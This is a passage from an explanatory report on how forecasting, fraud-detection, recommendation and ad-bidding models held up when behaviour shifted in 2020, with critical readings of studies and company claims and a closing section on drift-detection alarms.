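The method had an RMSE of 1,086 MW during lockdown, compared with 2,453 MW for a combination of the same seven models without corrections. The uncorrected combination was a weak baseline because the seven models were trained only on data up to 2018 and never retrained. TabICL, a pretrained model that received each new day's data, was a stronger baseline. Its error was 2,944 MW without information about the restrictions and 1,133 MW with an index of government responses to the pandemic. The index served the same purpose as the case counts in the Chinese shopping data.

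### Three neural networks in Portugal

*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) tests whether some kinds of neural network withstand a shock better than others without repair. It compares three designs on day-ahead forecasts of Portugal's national load. N-BEATS is a deep stack of simple layers, an LSTM carries a memory forward through the sequence, and a TCN slides filters along it. Their MAPEs were close in 2019, at 2.00% for N-BEATS, 2.09% for the LSTM and 2.24% for the TCN.

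The researchers retrained the best version of each network on data from 2009 to 2018, checked it on 2019, and tested it on 2020. The networks received the latest seven or ten days of load as input, but nobody updated their weights during 2020. N-BEATS and the LSTM lost the most accuracy in spring, while the TCN lost much less.

Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the TCN may have underfitted, capturing the old patterns less closely and so losing less accuracy when they changed. The 2019 ranking fits this explanation, but the TCN was only 0.15 percentage points behind the LSTM that year, which seems too small a gap to explain a clear difference in spring 2020. The comparison also covers only one version of each design in one country. Comparing looser and tighter fits of the same design would test the explanation better.

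### The competition

In 2021, the data platform IEEE DataPort hosted a competition to forecast an undisclosed city's hourly electricity load 16 to 40 hours ahead. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), which uses the same data, describes how the city's electricity use changed from a daily cycle to a nearly constant level in March 2020.

Contestants forecast the load for 30 days in January and February 2021, and the organisers released the actual figures one day at a time. Twenty teams finished, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues found that only nine clearly beat a naive benchmark that copied the latest available day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). All the top teams used data from recent days. Farrokhabadi's leaderboard in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists a mean absolute error of 10.8 MW for the winners, about 1% of the city's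 average load, and 15.5 MW for the benchmark.

The winners, two of the three researchers behind the French study, applied the Kalman filter to several kinds of model and combined the results. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load*, report that adaptation cut the error of their linear model from 22.8 to 11.2 MW. In a neural network, they used the filter to adjust only the last layer, which cut the error from 16.7 to as little as 12.3 MW. Retraining a random forest on all the data every day gave an error of 15.0 MW, hardly better than the benchmark. Part of the winners' advantage came from correcting the weather forecasts supplied to contestants, a step unrelated to the pandemic that cut the average temperature error in 2020 from 3.0°C to 1.7°C.

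The best Q for the linear model came from 2020 data. A newer filter called VIKING, which estimates the variances continuously, did almost as well, with an error of 11.5 MW. Raising Q once, in March 2020, and then returning it to zero gave the additive model an error of 28.4 MW, worse than the 22.7 MW it had with no adaptation. This was probably because the filter, with Q at zero, could not adapt away from the conditions of spring 2020.

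De Vilmarest and Goude also made frequent manual changes during the competition. One day they replaced the combination with a single model that had done well the week before. They later calculated that keeping their original procedure would have given an error of 10.5 MW instead of 10.8 MW. The changes made the forecasts slightly worse, even though they were made by experts who saw their results every day.

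### The energy crisis of 2022

The competition began its test ten months after the first lockdowns, so contestants had plenty of pandemic data. Farrokhabadi and colleagues therefore doubted whether the methods would cope with a different shock. France had such a shock in autumn 2022, when electricity prices reached record levels, many nuclear plants were out of service and the government asked people to save energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, found that from 10 October to 1 March, load was on average 10.6% below what the temperature and time of year implied. Adding mobile-phone data on how many people were at work cut the MAPE of their best combination of models from 1.8% to 1.6%.

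*Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasting methods on the six months from September 2022. An unadapted additive model had a MAPE of 3.5%, a Kalman filter 1.9%, and a new method that lets the weights change smoothly over time 1.5%. The researchers had chosen the new method's settings on data from April and May 2020, so data from one shock helped with the next. The 2022 shock was easier in one respect, because demand took about five weeks to reach its new level. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well the methods work in the first days of a sudden break.

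De Vilmarest and colleagues, one of whom works at RTE, have since applied the method to French load with forecasts from three weather models. Combining the three reduced the errors for 2023 and 2024. Other researchers are trying different approaches, such as the pretrained time-series models in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) and an agent that tracks overlapping events in *ElecLoad* (2026).

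### Why electricity was the easiest case

The Kalman filter needs the outcome of each forecast, which electricity meters supply within a day. The grid normally meets all demand, even when the forecast was wrong, so the meters record almost all of it.

How quickly the data arrived mattered more than how much of it there was. Obst and colleagues used a separate model for each half-hour of the day, so each model received only one new observation a day, but this was enough to cut the first month's error by more than 40%. If the readings had arrived 31 days late, as fraud reports may, the filter would have first corrected for lockdown on 16 April, after the worst month had ended.

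## Payment fraud detection in 2020 and 2021

A bank needs more time to check a fraud model than a grid operator needs to check an electricity forecast. If the model lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank may learn of it only weeks later, when the cardholder reads a statement. In the spring of 2020, honest customers began to shop in ways that had suggested theft before the pandemic, and banks had to adjust before they knew which unusual payments were genuine.

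### How a model scores a payment

Fraud models compare each payment with the card's history because a thief with a stolen card number usually doesn't know how the card's owner shops. Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks, describes comparing a card's average spending over six or eight weeks with its spending in the past week or day. In its example, Allan normally spends $1,000 a week and Bob $500, so a $1,000 week is unusual only for Bob. Bob may only have replaced a broken dishwasher, so the model also uses signs such as several similar payments in quick succession or purchases at hours when Bob is usually asleep.

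Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes how the card company American Express combines such signs. Its model runs each payment through more than 1,000 decision trees, which check, for example, whether the customer has visited the shop in the past six months. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees produce a probability of fraud. If it exceeds a threshold, American Express declines the card and texts the customer to ask whether they made the payment.

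Lockdown produced several warning signs of fraud at once. In *Only The Adaptive Survive*, Excell, the founder of Featurespace, another seller of fraud detection, reports that the company saw 81% more card-not-present (mostly online) payments on 1 April 2020 than a month earlier. A first-time online shopper has no history of online purchases for comparison. A bulk order resembles a thief's spending spree before the card is reported, and a new delivery address is also suspicious because a thief needs one to receive the goods. *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them* (Kahn, 2020) gives Mastercard's example of a manager working at home who uses a personal laptop and a company card registered to the office to buy something for delivery to a colleague's house.

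New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) suggests that false alarms may have disproportionately affected low-income and minority customers, who had been more likely to pay cash in shops. This is plausible because cash leaves no card history, but the article gives no data to support it.

### Honest customers and criminals

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which genuine customers change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, in which criminals adapt to a firm's defences. Both can change how likely the same kind of payment is to be fraudulent.

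Suppose a bank normally sees 1,000 large first-time grocery orders online in a week, of which 20 (2%) are fraudulent. Lockdown then raises the number of genuine orders from 980 to 9,800. If criminals carry on as before, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.2%, and a model that still estimates 2% overestimates the risk about tenfold. This is concept drift, even though only honest customers have changed their behaviour. If the bank then relaxes its checks on groceries and criminals respond by placing 200 such orders, the chance returns to 2% and the bank faces ten times as many frauds of this kind as before lockdown.

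Criminals moved towards ordinary goods. Feedzai's co-founder Pedro Bizarro told Kahn that criminals had often tried to buy very expensive things, but some of these, such as high-priced airline tickets, were no longer available. Feedzai was seeing more of what he called "sugar and rice" fraud, in which criminals buy groceries and other everyday goods because these purchases are less likely to stand out.

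In American Banker's *Fraud and Security*, two American Express managers recalled that fraud had moved online along with honest spending. They also saw a temporary rise in card testing, in which criminals try one card number after another to find those that work. One of the managers knew of no new type of card fraud, which suggests that criminals targeting American Express mostly moved their existing methods online.

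### Why labels arrive late

Many fraud labels come from chargebacks, which reverse a payment after the cardholder disputes it. Suppose a thief uses a card on 20 March, the owner notices in mid-April and the bank confirms the fraud in May. Until then, the payment looks genuine in the bank's records, and a model retrained in early April would learn to treat similar payments as safe.

This delay limits how far a bank can copy Instacart, which retrained on ten days of data. Bizarro told Kahn that five days of payments at a large national bank, or tens of millions of transactions, were enough to train a good model. But many of the frauds in the most recent five days will not yet have labels.

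Tax and colleagues point out that automatic blocks also hide labels, because a payment that never went through can't lead to a chargeback. A cardholder's reply to a text message can supply the missing label within minutes. During 2020, American Express added features to its new model to analyse these replies faster. But the replies cover only payments that the model already suspected, so they don't help identify the frauds it missed.

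### How a small error rate swamps investigators

Fraud is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and the model catches 80 of them. The table shows the effect of tripling the share of genuine payments that the model flags.

| | 0.5% of genuine payments flagged | 1.5% of genuine payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
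| Frauds caught | 80 | 80 |
| Genuine payments flagged | about 500 | about 1,500 |
| Total alerts | about 580 | about 1,580 |
| Share of alerts that are real fraud | 14% | 5% |

The model catches as many frauds as before, and 98.5% of genuine payments still raise no alert. But investigators now have almost three times as many alerts to check. If they have time for only 580 and pick them at random, they will find about 29 frauds instead of 80. They can find more by checking the highest scores first, provided the model still ranks payments well.

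A bank can instead raise the threshold, which reduces alerts but lets more fraud through. Michal Pechoucek of the security company Avast told Kahn that firms with too many false alarms either raise the threshold or switch the system off. He added that sophisticated hackers might set off false alarms before an attack so that analysts would learn to ignore the alerts.

### A French bank's payments

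*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) contains the best measurements of a fraud model's decline over this period. A major French bank gave the researchers records of online card payments from 2018 to 2021, covering 3 million payments in one country and 20 million in another. For each country, they trained a LightGBM decision-tree model on three-quarters of the 2018 data, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the 2020 data.

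| | Country A, 2018 | Country A, 2020 | Country B, 2018 | Country B, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 90.0% | 66.5% | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| F1 | 21.52% | 0.70% | 17.15% | 0.48% |

F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The researchers set the threshold so that the number of alerts equalled the number of frauds, which makes the two shares equal and gives F1 the same value. In country A, a bank that had 1,000 frauds and flagged the 1,000 riskiest-looking payments would have caught about 215 frauds in the 2018 data and seven in the 2020 data.

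F1 fell much further than AUC because it depends only on the top of the ranking. In 2020 the model still gave a typical fraud a higher score than a typical genuine payment. But frauds are so rare that a small fraction of genuine payments with very high scores is enough to push almost all the frauds out of the top. Unusual shopping during lockdown could have raised the scores of some genuine payments this much, although the researchers don't identify which payments moved up the ranking.

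They also tested eight anomaly detectors, which train only on genuine payments and flag whatever looks different. In theory, such methods should withstand new kinds of fraud if honest behaviour stays the same, but in 2020 it changed. Two of the detectors, ECOD and COPOD, kept roughly the same AUC, but it was only 62% to 65% in country A and 50% to 54% in country B, little better than guessing. Another, based on each payment's nearest neighbours, fell from 69% to 56% in country A. Even after its decline, LightGBM had the highest AUC in both countries.

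These results can't show how much of the decline the pandemic caused, because fraud models also decay in normal times. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) found that a model without updates performed much worse than expected on later data. Training a model on 2016 data and testing it on 2018 data would have given a baseline for this ordinary drift, but the French records don't go back that far.

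The records also combine two independent datasets, one for 2018 and 2019 and the other for 2020 and 2021, so differences in how the bank compiled them could look like changes in behaviour. The "2020" test may include payments from 2021. Most importantly, the researchers never updated the model, whereas American Express updates its own at least once a year. The study therefore shows how badly a model can fail without updates, which is probably much worse than what the bank's customers experienced. LUSIS, a payments-software company, sponsored the research and employs one of the authors.

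### What the companies reported

Firms that sold automated models generally said their models had coped. Excell told Heaven that people's spending was "a contraction of their old habits", with fewer of the purchases that raise suspicion, such as expensive ones and those made in new places. Featurespace's engineers had to adjust only for a surge in sales of garden equipment and power tools, which are unusual and moderately expensive purchases.

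Excell later wrote that Featurespace's customer profiles began adapting within 48 hours of lockdown and that detection rates stayed stable. This is plausible because a profile is an input, so new payments change it even if the model stays the same. Recent orders helped DoorDash's old model recover in a similar way. A Featurespace case study with the payment processor TSYS reports three interrupted customer transactions for every genuine fraud during the pandemic, and six for digital payments. If these ratios are false alarms per fraud caught, 25% of alerts were real, or 14% for digital payments. The digital figure matches the calmer column of the false-alarm example, but without a comparable ratio for 2019, it doesn't show whether performance held steady.

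Feedzai's accounts are harder to reconcile. Kahn reported in April 2020 that the company was retraining its systems on new data. But in a post almost three months into the crisis, Feedzai wrote that it had not needed to adjust its models or thresholds. Perhaps it retrained for some clients and not others. In the same post, it reported a flat alert rate and a very stable number of alerts while the number of payments fell steeply. These can't both be true, because the same number of alerts among fewer payments is a higher rate. Feedzai also reported unchanged fraud detection, but some chargebacks for those months had probably not arrived yet.

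Cybersource came to a different conclusion, but each company's account favoured what it sold, and Cybersource sells the services of human analysts alongside its software. Its analysts changed rules to remove false alarms and added a separate "COVID-19 Score" while the models adapted. It warned that most companies offering machine learning needed an average of 90 days to introduce a new model.

The trade press was more pessimistic. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* claims that fraud systems were producing "dramatically more false positives" while many firms had fewer staff to investigate them, but it gives no false-alarm rate. WatersTechnology's *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* makes a similar claim. The two articles hardly count as independent evidence, because both publishers belong to Infopro Digital and the articles share much of a sentence about systems struggling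 to cope.

Total fraud losses don't show whether card-fraud models failed either. Chrysalis Investments, an investor in Featurespace, put British fraud losses in the first half of 2021 at over £750 million, up 30% on a year earlier. Losses from scams that trick customers into sending the money themselves rose 71% to £355 million, which implies that these scams made up roughly 85% of the increase. Models that look for stolen cards are not designed to stop such scams, so the rise is weak evidence that those models failed. Loss totals also leave out genuine payments that banks declined by mistake.

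### American Express's delayed model

Tech Brew reported that in February 2020 American Express was almost ready to introduce a new fraud detection model, called Gen X, and expected to finish it in March. When lockdowns began, many of the model's assumptions no longer made sense, and the company decided to overhaul it. Meanwhile, American Express kept using the older model, and fraud managers wrote overrides for types of payment that it would probably have treated as suspicious.

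The overhaul was slow partly because computing capacity was scarce. From about March to September, testing one idea took up to a month instead of the usual few weeks. Staff blamed a shortage at their cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, which declined to share usage figures. The team in India worked at weekends, when servers were easier to get. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The process took nearly a year, when it should have taken about three months.

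The managers saw no sudden crisis after the launch, but the company gave no false-alarm rates for either model. New America credits Gen X, the delayed model, with a 30% improvement over older systems, but Tech Brew gives that figure for American Express's first machine-learning model, from 2014. The figure is therefore not a measure of Gen X's performance in the pandemic.

### AI shopping agents

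By 2026, fraud models had to handle another change in what a normal purchase looks like, this time from AI shopping agents. This software takes a short request from a customer, compares products and pays for one. In June 2026, TechRadar's *When AI agents start shopping for us* reported that bots completed under 1% of all orders.

When AI agents make purchases, fraud models lose some of their inputs. Signifyd, which sells fraud protection to shops, notes that an agent's purchase involves no mouse movement, hesitation or familiar path to the checkout. Automation has also long been a warning sign, and PayPal still lists "indicators of non-human behavior" among its risk signals, on a page about protecting sellers when agents make purchases. As more honest customers use agents, this signal will overstate the risk of fraud, just as first-time grocery orders did in 2020.

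Financial IT reported that Chargebacks911, which sells help with disputed payments, had warned that fraud systems were mistaking AI agents' purchases for bot attacks and declining them. Such mistakes are hard to detect because, as Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* explains, declining a valid purchase leaves no chargeback or dispute to analyse. The agent might buy from another shop without the customer knowing or complaining.

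A direct test would compare how often the same shops decline genuine orders from agents and from people. The payment data in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) don't separate agents' orders from people's. Over the long Thanksgiving weekend of 2025, daily declines for suspected fraud were 31% higher than on a typical November day and payment attempts were 20% higher, so these declines per attempt rose by about 9%. More fraud, unusual holiday shopping or agents could each explain the increase.

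Agents could also make many customers' purchases change at the same time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which different AI models, shopping in a mock online store, favoured very different products from the same range. A customer who switched agents might therefore suddenly seem to have different tastes, and an update to a popular agent could have the same effect on many customers at once.

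Defences designed for AI agents are at an early stage. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) describes a system that combines a fraud model with checks on each agent's permissions. In simulated payments, the system detected 99.7% of attempts to impersonate an agent but only 72% of attacks that compromised a genuine one. Ogunsusi notes that the system still needs testing on real purchases.

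*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) examines fraud against the agents, including overcharging by genuine sellers, which identity checks can't detect. Srivastava and Paul, who work for the company Gordon AI, measured a median payment of $0.007. One human review costs about a dollar, or 143 times as much. American Express and Cybersource relied on people to correct their systems in 2020, but for payments this small, checking individual alerts by hand would cost far more than the fraud.

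## Recommendations, search ranking and online advertising during the lockdowns

An online shop usually learns within minutes whether a visitor clicked on a recommendation, while a bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent. Recommendation and search systems could therefore start learning from people's lockdown behavior almost at once. Platforms rarely publish measurements of their own rankings, so how well these systems adapted in 2020 is mostly unknown.

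### How a ranking learns from clicks

A recommender gives each product a score for each visitor, often an estimated probability of a click or purchase, and displays the products with the highest scores. A search engine ranks the products that match a customer's query in much the same way. Both train on logs of what people saw and what they then clicked or bought. The inputs usually include a profile of the visitor's past behaviour and data on how other visitors responded to each product.

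Lockdown made customer profiles and product histories less useful. The profile of a customer who had bought office shirts for years still favored office shirts, even though she now needed something to wear at home. A newly listed cloth mask had no clicks or purchases to use in estimating its appeal. Engineers call this lack of history the cold-start problem. It also applied to customers, since many people were shopping online for the first time.

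A recommender also limits its own training data, because people can only click on what it shows them. For example, suppose a shop's front page has room for 20 of its 1,000 products. The model estimates that 3% of visitors who see a certain blouse will buy it and that only 1% would buy a pair of leggings, so the page shows the blouse and not the leggings. Lockdown then cuts the true rate for the blouse to 1.5% and raises the rate for the leggings to 6%. After retraining, the estimate for the blouse falls to 1.5%, but the estimate for the leggings is still 1% because nobody saw them. The page still shows the blouse, although the leggings would sell four times as well. Because of this feedback loop, the shop will notice a collapse in demand for a product on the page sooner than a surge in demand for one that isn't.

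Showing some items regardless of their scores provides the missing evidence but loses some sales. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a version of this method for platforms that rank people's posts. Engineers set aside a group of creators, give them all the average score, and retrain the model on data from that group. Search also weakens the loop, because customers can look for products that the front page doesn't show.

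### Why frequent retraining helped

Grubhub's recommender trained every day on the latest four days of data, so by the fifth day of a lockdown it would have been training only on lockdown behaviour. A model refitted each January would have had no lockdown data until January 2021. Frequent retraining helps most when the training window is short and outcomes arrive quickly. Many recommenders met both conditions, so they probably recovered within days or weeks, although no platform seems to have published a test comparing retraining schedules through the spring of 2020.

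In calm periods, frequent retraining can look like a waste of money, as it did in Zanotti's tests on Walmart sales. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes a model that ranks listings on Airbnb. The model's ranking quality fell by less than 0.1% in the month after its training data ended, and the engineers concluded that they didn't need to retrain it often. But their chart shows the model's lead over an older one, so it would hide any decline that both models shared. First-hand accounts of how travel sites' rankings performed in March 2020 are hard to find.

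### Face masks at Etsy

In early April 2020, news spread that the American government was about to recommend face masks. Josh Silverman, the chief executive of Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, typed "face masks" into the site's search engine and got many Halloween masks, according to Fortune's *How selling $133 million worth of face masks in April helps Etsy* (2020). This was concept drift, because shoppers using the same search term now wanted a different product.

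Craft Industry Alliance reported that Etsy's data team retrained the search algorithm to rank fabric masks above Halloween masks and skincare, and that sellers sold more than 12 million fabric masks in April. The retraining probably helped, but Etsy was also asking its sellers to make masks, so customers had more of them to find. Etsy gained 6.5 million new buyers that month, according to a company engineering post (Etsy, 2022). Neither account includes a measure of search quality before and after the retraining.

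### Leggings at Stitch Fix

Stitch Fix sends customers boxes of clothes to try on at home. Algorithms suggest items to several thousand human stylists, who make the final choice. Stephanie Yee, the company's vice-president of data science, said in the podcast interview *How Stitch Fix Relies on Data Science* that requests for clothes to wear while working from home rose about tenfold. Stitch Fix (2020) reported that sales of athleisure, such as leggings and yoga pants, were up 350% on a year earlier. Neither figure measures a model's error, and part of the rise in sales came from the company expanding its women's athleisure range by more than 150%.

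Two Stitch Fix managers emphasised different parts of the recovery. Yee argued that algorithms adapt much faster than people because retraining thousands of stylists takes time, and said the company updated some algorithms every week. Tatsiana Maskalevich, its director of data science, gave more credit to the stylists. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reported that stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes because the algorithms were "out of the loop". The two accounts are compatible if the stylists compensated for the algorithms until there was enough new data. Stitch Fix was unusually well placed to collect that data because about 85% of its customers comment on what they receive.

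Yee also recalled that one of her data scientists feared in April that they would have to start all their experiments again, but they didn't have to. To forecast how much clothing to buy a year ahead, the team kept the model and changed its assumptions, with help from a colleague who had been an epidemiologist. Weekly updates couldn't have replaced this judgement, because recent purchases contained no information about when offices would reopen.

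### What Amazon changed

Amazon deliberately removed many of its recommendations in the spring of 2020, so their disappearance is not evidence that its recommender broke. In mid-March its homepage began to feature only e-books and other digital items. Amazon later removed the lists headed "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who bought this item also bought" from product pages, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Trying to Get Shoppers to Buy Less*. It did so because it lacked warehouse capacity, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report that the Bangkok Post published as *Amazon Retools With Unusual Goal*.

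Amazon may also have begun to promote items that outside sellers shipped themselves, but this is less certain. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one as the default for the "Buy Now" button, a position known as the Buy Box. An estimated 80% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box (Raval 2022, *Steering in One Click*). The algorithm that chooses the seller normally favours offers shipped from Amazon's own warehouses, which were running weeks late in March 2020.

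An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that some of the company's emergency changes had caused an "error" in how it chose featured offers (*Amazon 'Bug' Was Hiding Products That Would Have Shipped Faster*). The error disadvantaged outside sellers by hiding offers that would have arrived sooner. Amazon said it had deployed a fix.

The claim that Amazon then favoured these sellers comes from people outside the company. Heaven's source, the head of Nozzle, said only that the algorithms "appear" to have changed. An adviser to sellers and a manager at the phone-accessory firm Tech Armor were more definite in Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Adjusted Buy Box Algorithm, Rewarding Merchant Fulfilled Orders*. The manager said that three weeks earlier, his self-shipped offer had lost to the same item shipped by Amazon even when his was 25% cheaper. One of the Journal's anonymous sources said that the self-shipped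 share of outside sellers' sales had risen from about 10% to 30% in a few weeks.

That rise doesn't settle the question. Amazon was urging sellers to ship orders themselves, and from mid-March it had accepted new stock mostly in categories such as groceries and baby products, as The Markup's *Amazon's Shifting Definition of What Is Essential* (2020) reported. Both policies would have raised the share even if the algorithm hadn't changed, and so would the long delays, because delivery time was already a factor in choosing the default offer.

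The Nation's opinion piece *How Amazon Used the Pandemic to Amass More Monopoly Power* argues that Amazon kept favouring its own slower deliveries. It describes a seller who had to raise the price of its Amazon-shipped goods sharply before customers could easily find its faster, self-shipped offer. Tech Armor and the adviser's clients had done the same. Sellers would hardly have needed to do this if the algorithm had strongly favoured self-shipped offers, so Amazon probably reduced the advantage of its own warehouses without removing it.

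Any change was temporary. Raval collected offers for about 800,000 products in four countries between December 2020 and January 2021 and estimated how the algorithm weighed them. Compared with Amazon's retail arm, a seller with perfect ratings that shipped its own orders faced a disadvantage equivalent to charging a 46% higher price. For a similar seller using Amazon's warehouses, the figure was 16%. Slower delivery may explain part of the difference, because the estimate didn't account for shipping time. A similar dataset from April 2020 would have shown whether the algorithm changed at that time.

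### News readers in Austria

Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation in the Perception of the Covid-19 Pandemic*, used reading logs from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard for one week in November 2019 and one week in each of the country's first three waves of infection. In the week of 22 March 2020, nearly all clicks went to articles related to COVID-19. The share had fallen to almost half in the week from the third wave, a year later.

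For each week, the researchers trained a separate copy of BERT4Rec, a model that uses the articles a reader has already opened to predict which one they will open next. They trained each copy on 80% of that week's data and tested it on 10%.

| | November 2019 | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next article was among the model's top ten | 27.7% | 37.4% | 37.9% | 38.2% |
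| Similarity of the ten recommendations | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Similarity here is the number of keywords two articles share divided by the number of distinct keywords they have in total, averaged over pairs of recommended articles. It was about 14 times as high in the first wave as before the pandemic, and still more than twice as high in the third.

The models became more accurate, probably because readers concentrated on fewer articles. The average article in the data received 290 clicks in the first-wave week, compared with 173 in November 2019, and it is easier to predict what people will read when they read the same things. The accuracy comparison doesn't show how well an old model would have performed, because Kolb and colleagues tested each model only on the week it was trained on. BERT4Rec can only recommend articles that were in its training data, so the November model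 could not have recommended March's articles. A news site using such a model has to retrain it constantly, even in normal times.

Kolb and colleagues interpret the drop in variety as a "filter bubble", in which a recommender shows people more and more of the same, but their data can't establish this. The newspaper was publishing far more about the virus and readers were choosing those articles, so even a recommender that just copied readers' habits would have made similar suggestions. The readers also never saw the models' recommendations, so no feedback loop could have formed. The measure may exaggerate the change too, because an article about school closures and one about intensive care count as similar if both carry the keyword "Coronavirus".

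### The price of a click

The pandemic also changed what companies paid for advertising. On Google, advertisers bid for a place beside the search results and pay when someone clicks. The price depends on rival bids, so it can fall when other advertisers cut their budgets. Amazon, for example, stopped much of its spending on Google search ads in March, according to the Journal's sources.

*Interpretable Deep Learning for Forecasting Online Advertising Costs* (Oldenburg, Han and Kaiser, 2023) used daily Google advertising records from Germany for 2019 to 2022. The best of the 16 combinations of models and inputs in its main comparison was a neural network called a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which received an advertiser's own past costs, clicks and budgets, along with the click prices of advertisers whose costs had followed a similar pattern. The network's average error on 60-day forecasts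 was 19.6%, compared with 26.4% for SARIMA, a standard statistical method that used only past prices.

The pandemic test ran two versions of the network on six travel advertisers. The errors are symmetric percentages, which normally means the difference between the forecast and the actual price is divided by their average.

| Forecast period | Advertiser's own data | With other advertisers' prices |
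|---|---|---|
| September and October 2019 | 24.4% | 22.7% |
| May and June 2020 | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| September and October 2020 | 52.8% | 32.9% |

On this scale, an error of 75% is equivalent to forecasting €2.20 for a click that costs €1. Both versions' errors were about three times as large in May and June as in the previous autumn. The network used prices from the previous 90 days, so a forecast starting on 1 May drew on prices from 1 February onward, and almost half of those days came before Germany's first restrictions.

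Oldenburg and colleagues call their method robust because the version with other advertisers' prices had the lower error in every period. In May and June, the difference in error was tiny compared with the variation among the six advertisers, so it may be due to chance. The autumn difference is more convincing, although six advertisers is still a very small sample.

The cost of a click fell suddenly at the start of the pandemic, while travel firms were cutting their budgets. By the summer, budgets had returned almost to their old level, but prices stayed low for the rest of the year. A model that had learned how budgets and prices moved together in 2019 would have predicted that prices would recover too. Before running the test, the researchers had reasoned that the pandemic shouldn't disturb their forecasts much, since the cost per click is a relative measure, but the results contradicted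 this.

### Automated bidding

Many advertisers let software choose their bids. They set a target, such as the most they want to pay for each sale, and the software estimates the conversion rate, which is the share of clicks that lead to a sale. Google's *Display Smart Bidding* describes a system that combines the two with information about the market to set a bid for each auction. In simplified form:

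bid per click = target cost per sale × predicted conversion rate

If a hotel will pay €50 in advertising for a booking and normally gets one from 4% of clicks, its bidding software bids €2 per click. If the true rate drops overnight to 1% and the software still predicts 4%, the hotel may pay up to €200 per booking. At 1,000 clicks a day, it would spend up to €14,000 in a week on 70 bookings, for which it was willing to pay €3,500.

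A customer who clicks today may book next week, and this label delay keeps the software from correcting itself at once. According to Google's *How to make target adjustments with Search Smart Bidding*, if most sales follow within seven days of the click, costs should adjust to a new conversion rate in about seven days. Cancellations add to the problem, because the software may already have trained on a booking as a success before the guest cancels it.

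Google acknowledged the problem while continuing to recommend automation. In May, the head of its advertising business warned in *Navigating the road ahead* (Dischler, 2020) that unpredictable changes in conversion rates were "challenging for any bid automation tool" and suggested that advertisers adjust their targets. Google's help page, *Managing Search Ads in response to COVID-19*, gave the same advice but added that automated bidding uses real-time signals to respond to volatile markets. Signals such as location and search terms can show that different people are searching, but they help less when the same people make the same searches and no longer book. The software can detect that change only from the missing sales.

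Changing the target works immediately, like Instacart's change of threshold, but someone has to change it back. If the hotel cuts its target to €12.50, the bid falls to the correct €0.50 while the software still predicts a rate of 4%. Once the software has learned the true rate of 1%, the bid drops to about €0.13, and the hotel will lose auctions worth winning.

Advertisers could already use Google's seasonality adjustment to tell the bidding software about a change in conversion rates, but Google had designed it for events they could anticipate. Google's *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding* (2019) gives the example of a weekend sale that usually raises the conversion rate by 50%. Search Engine Land's *Why you shouldn't use Google Ads' seasonality adjustments for COVID-19 fluctuations* advised against using the tool in the pandemic because it was meant for short-term changes.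 In March 2020, advertisers didn't know how far conversion rates would fall or when they would recover.

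## How firms detected broken models and kept them running

An advertiser that saw one conversion rate fall could change its bids by hand, but a company with hundreds of models first had to find out which ones were failing. It could measure accuracy once the actual outcomes were known, or check whether the inputs still resembled the training data without waiting for outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same division in current practice, where engineers test the inputs for changes in their distribution, P(X), and the prediction errors for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, P(Y|X).

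### Alarms on errors

An alarm on errors has to tell a lasting decline from one bad day. A cumulative-sum test does this by adding up the excess error:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's error − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal error and k is a small allowance for random variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose a forecast normally misses by 5%, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the limit is 10. A single day with an error of 12% raises S to 6, and six normal days bring it back to zero. If the error rises to 8% and stays there, S grows by 2 a day and passes the limit on the sixth day. An error of 20% sets off the alarm on the first day.

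Prediction errors in March 2020 were often large enough to trigger an alarm as soon as outcomes were known, so the main delay was waiting for those outcomes. An alarm must also track the right quantity. For example, an alarm on Instacart's found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers found in stores, would have gone off when the shelves emptied, even if the model's probabilities had all been right.

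### Alarms on inputs

The population stability index compares the share of cases in each category, or in each range of a numerical input, between old and new data:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose online payments rise from 20% to 50% of all payments.

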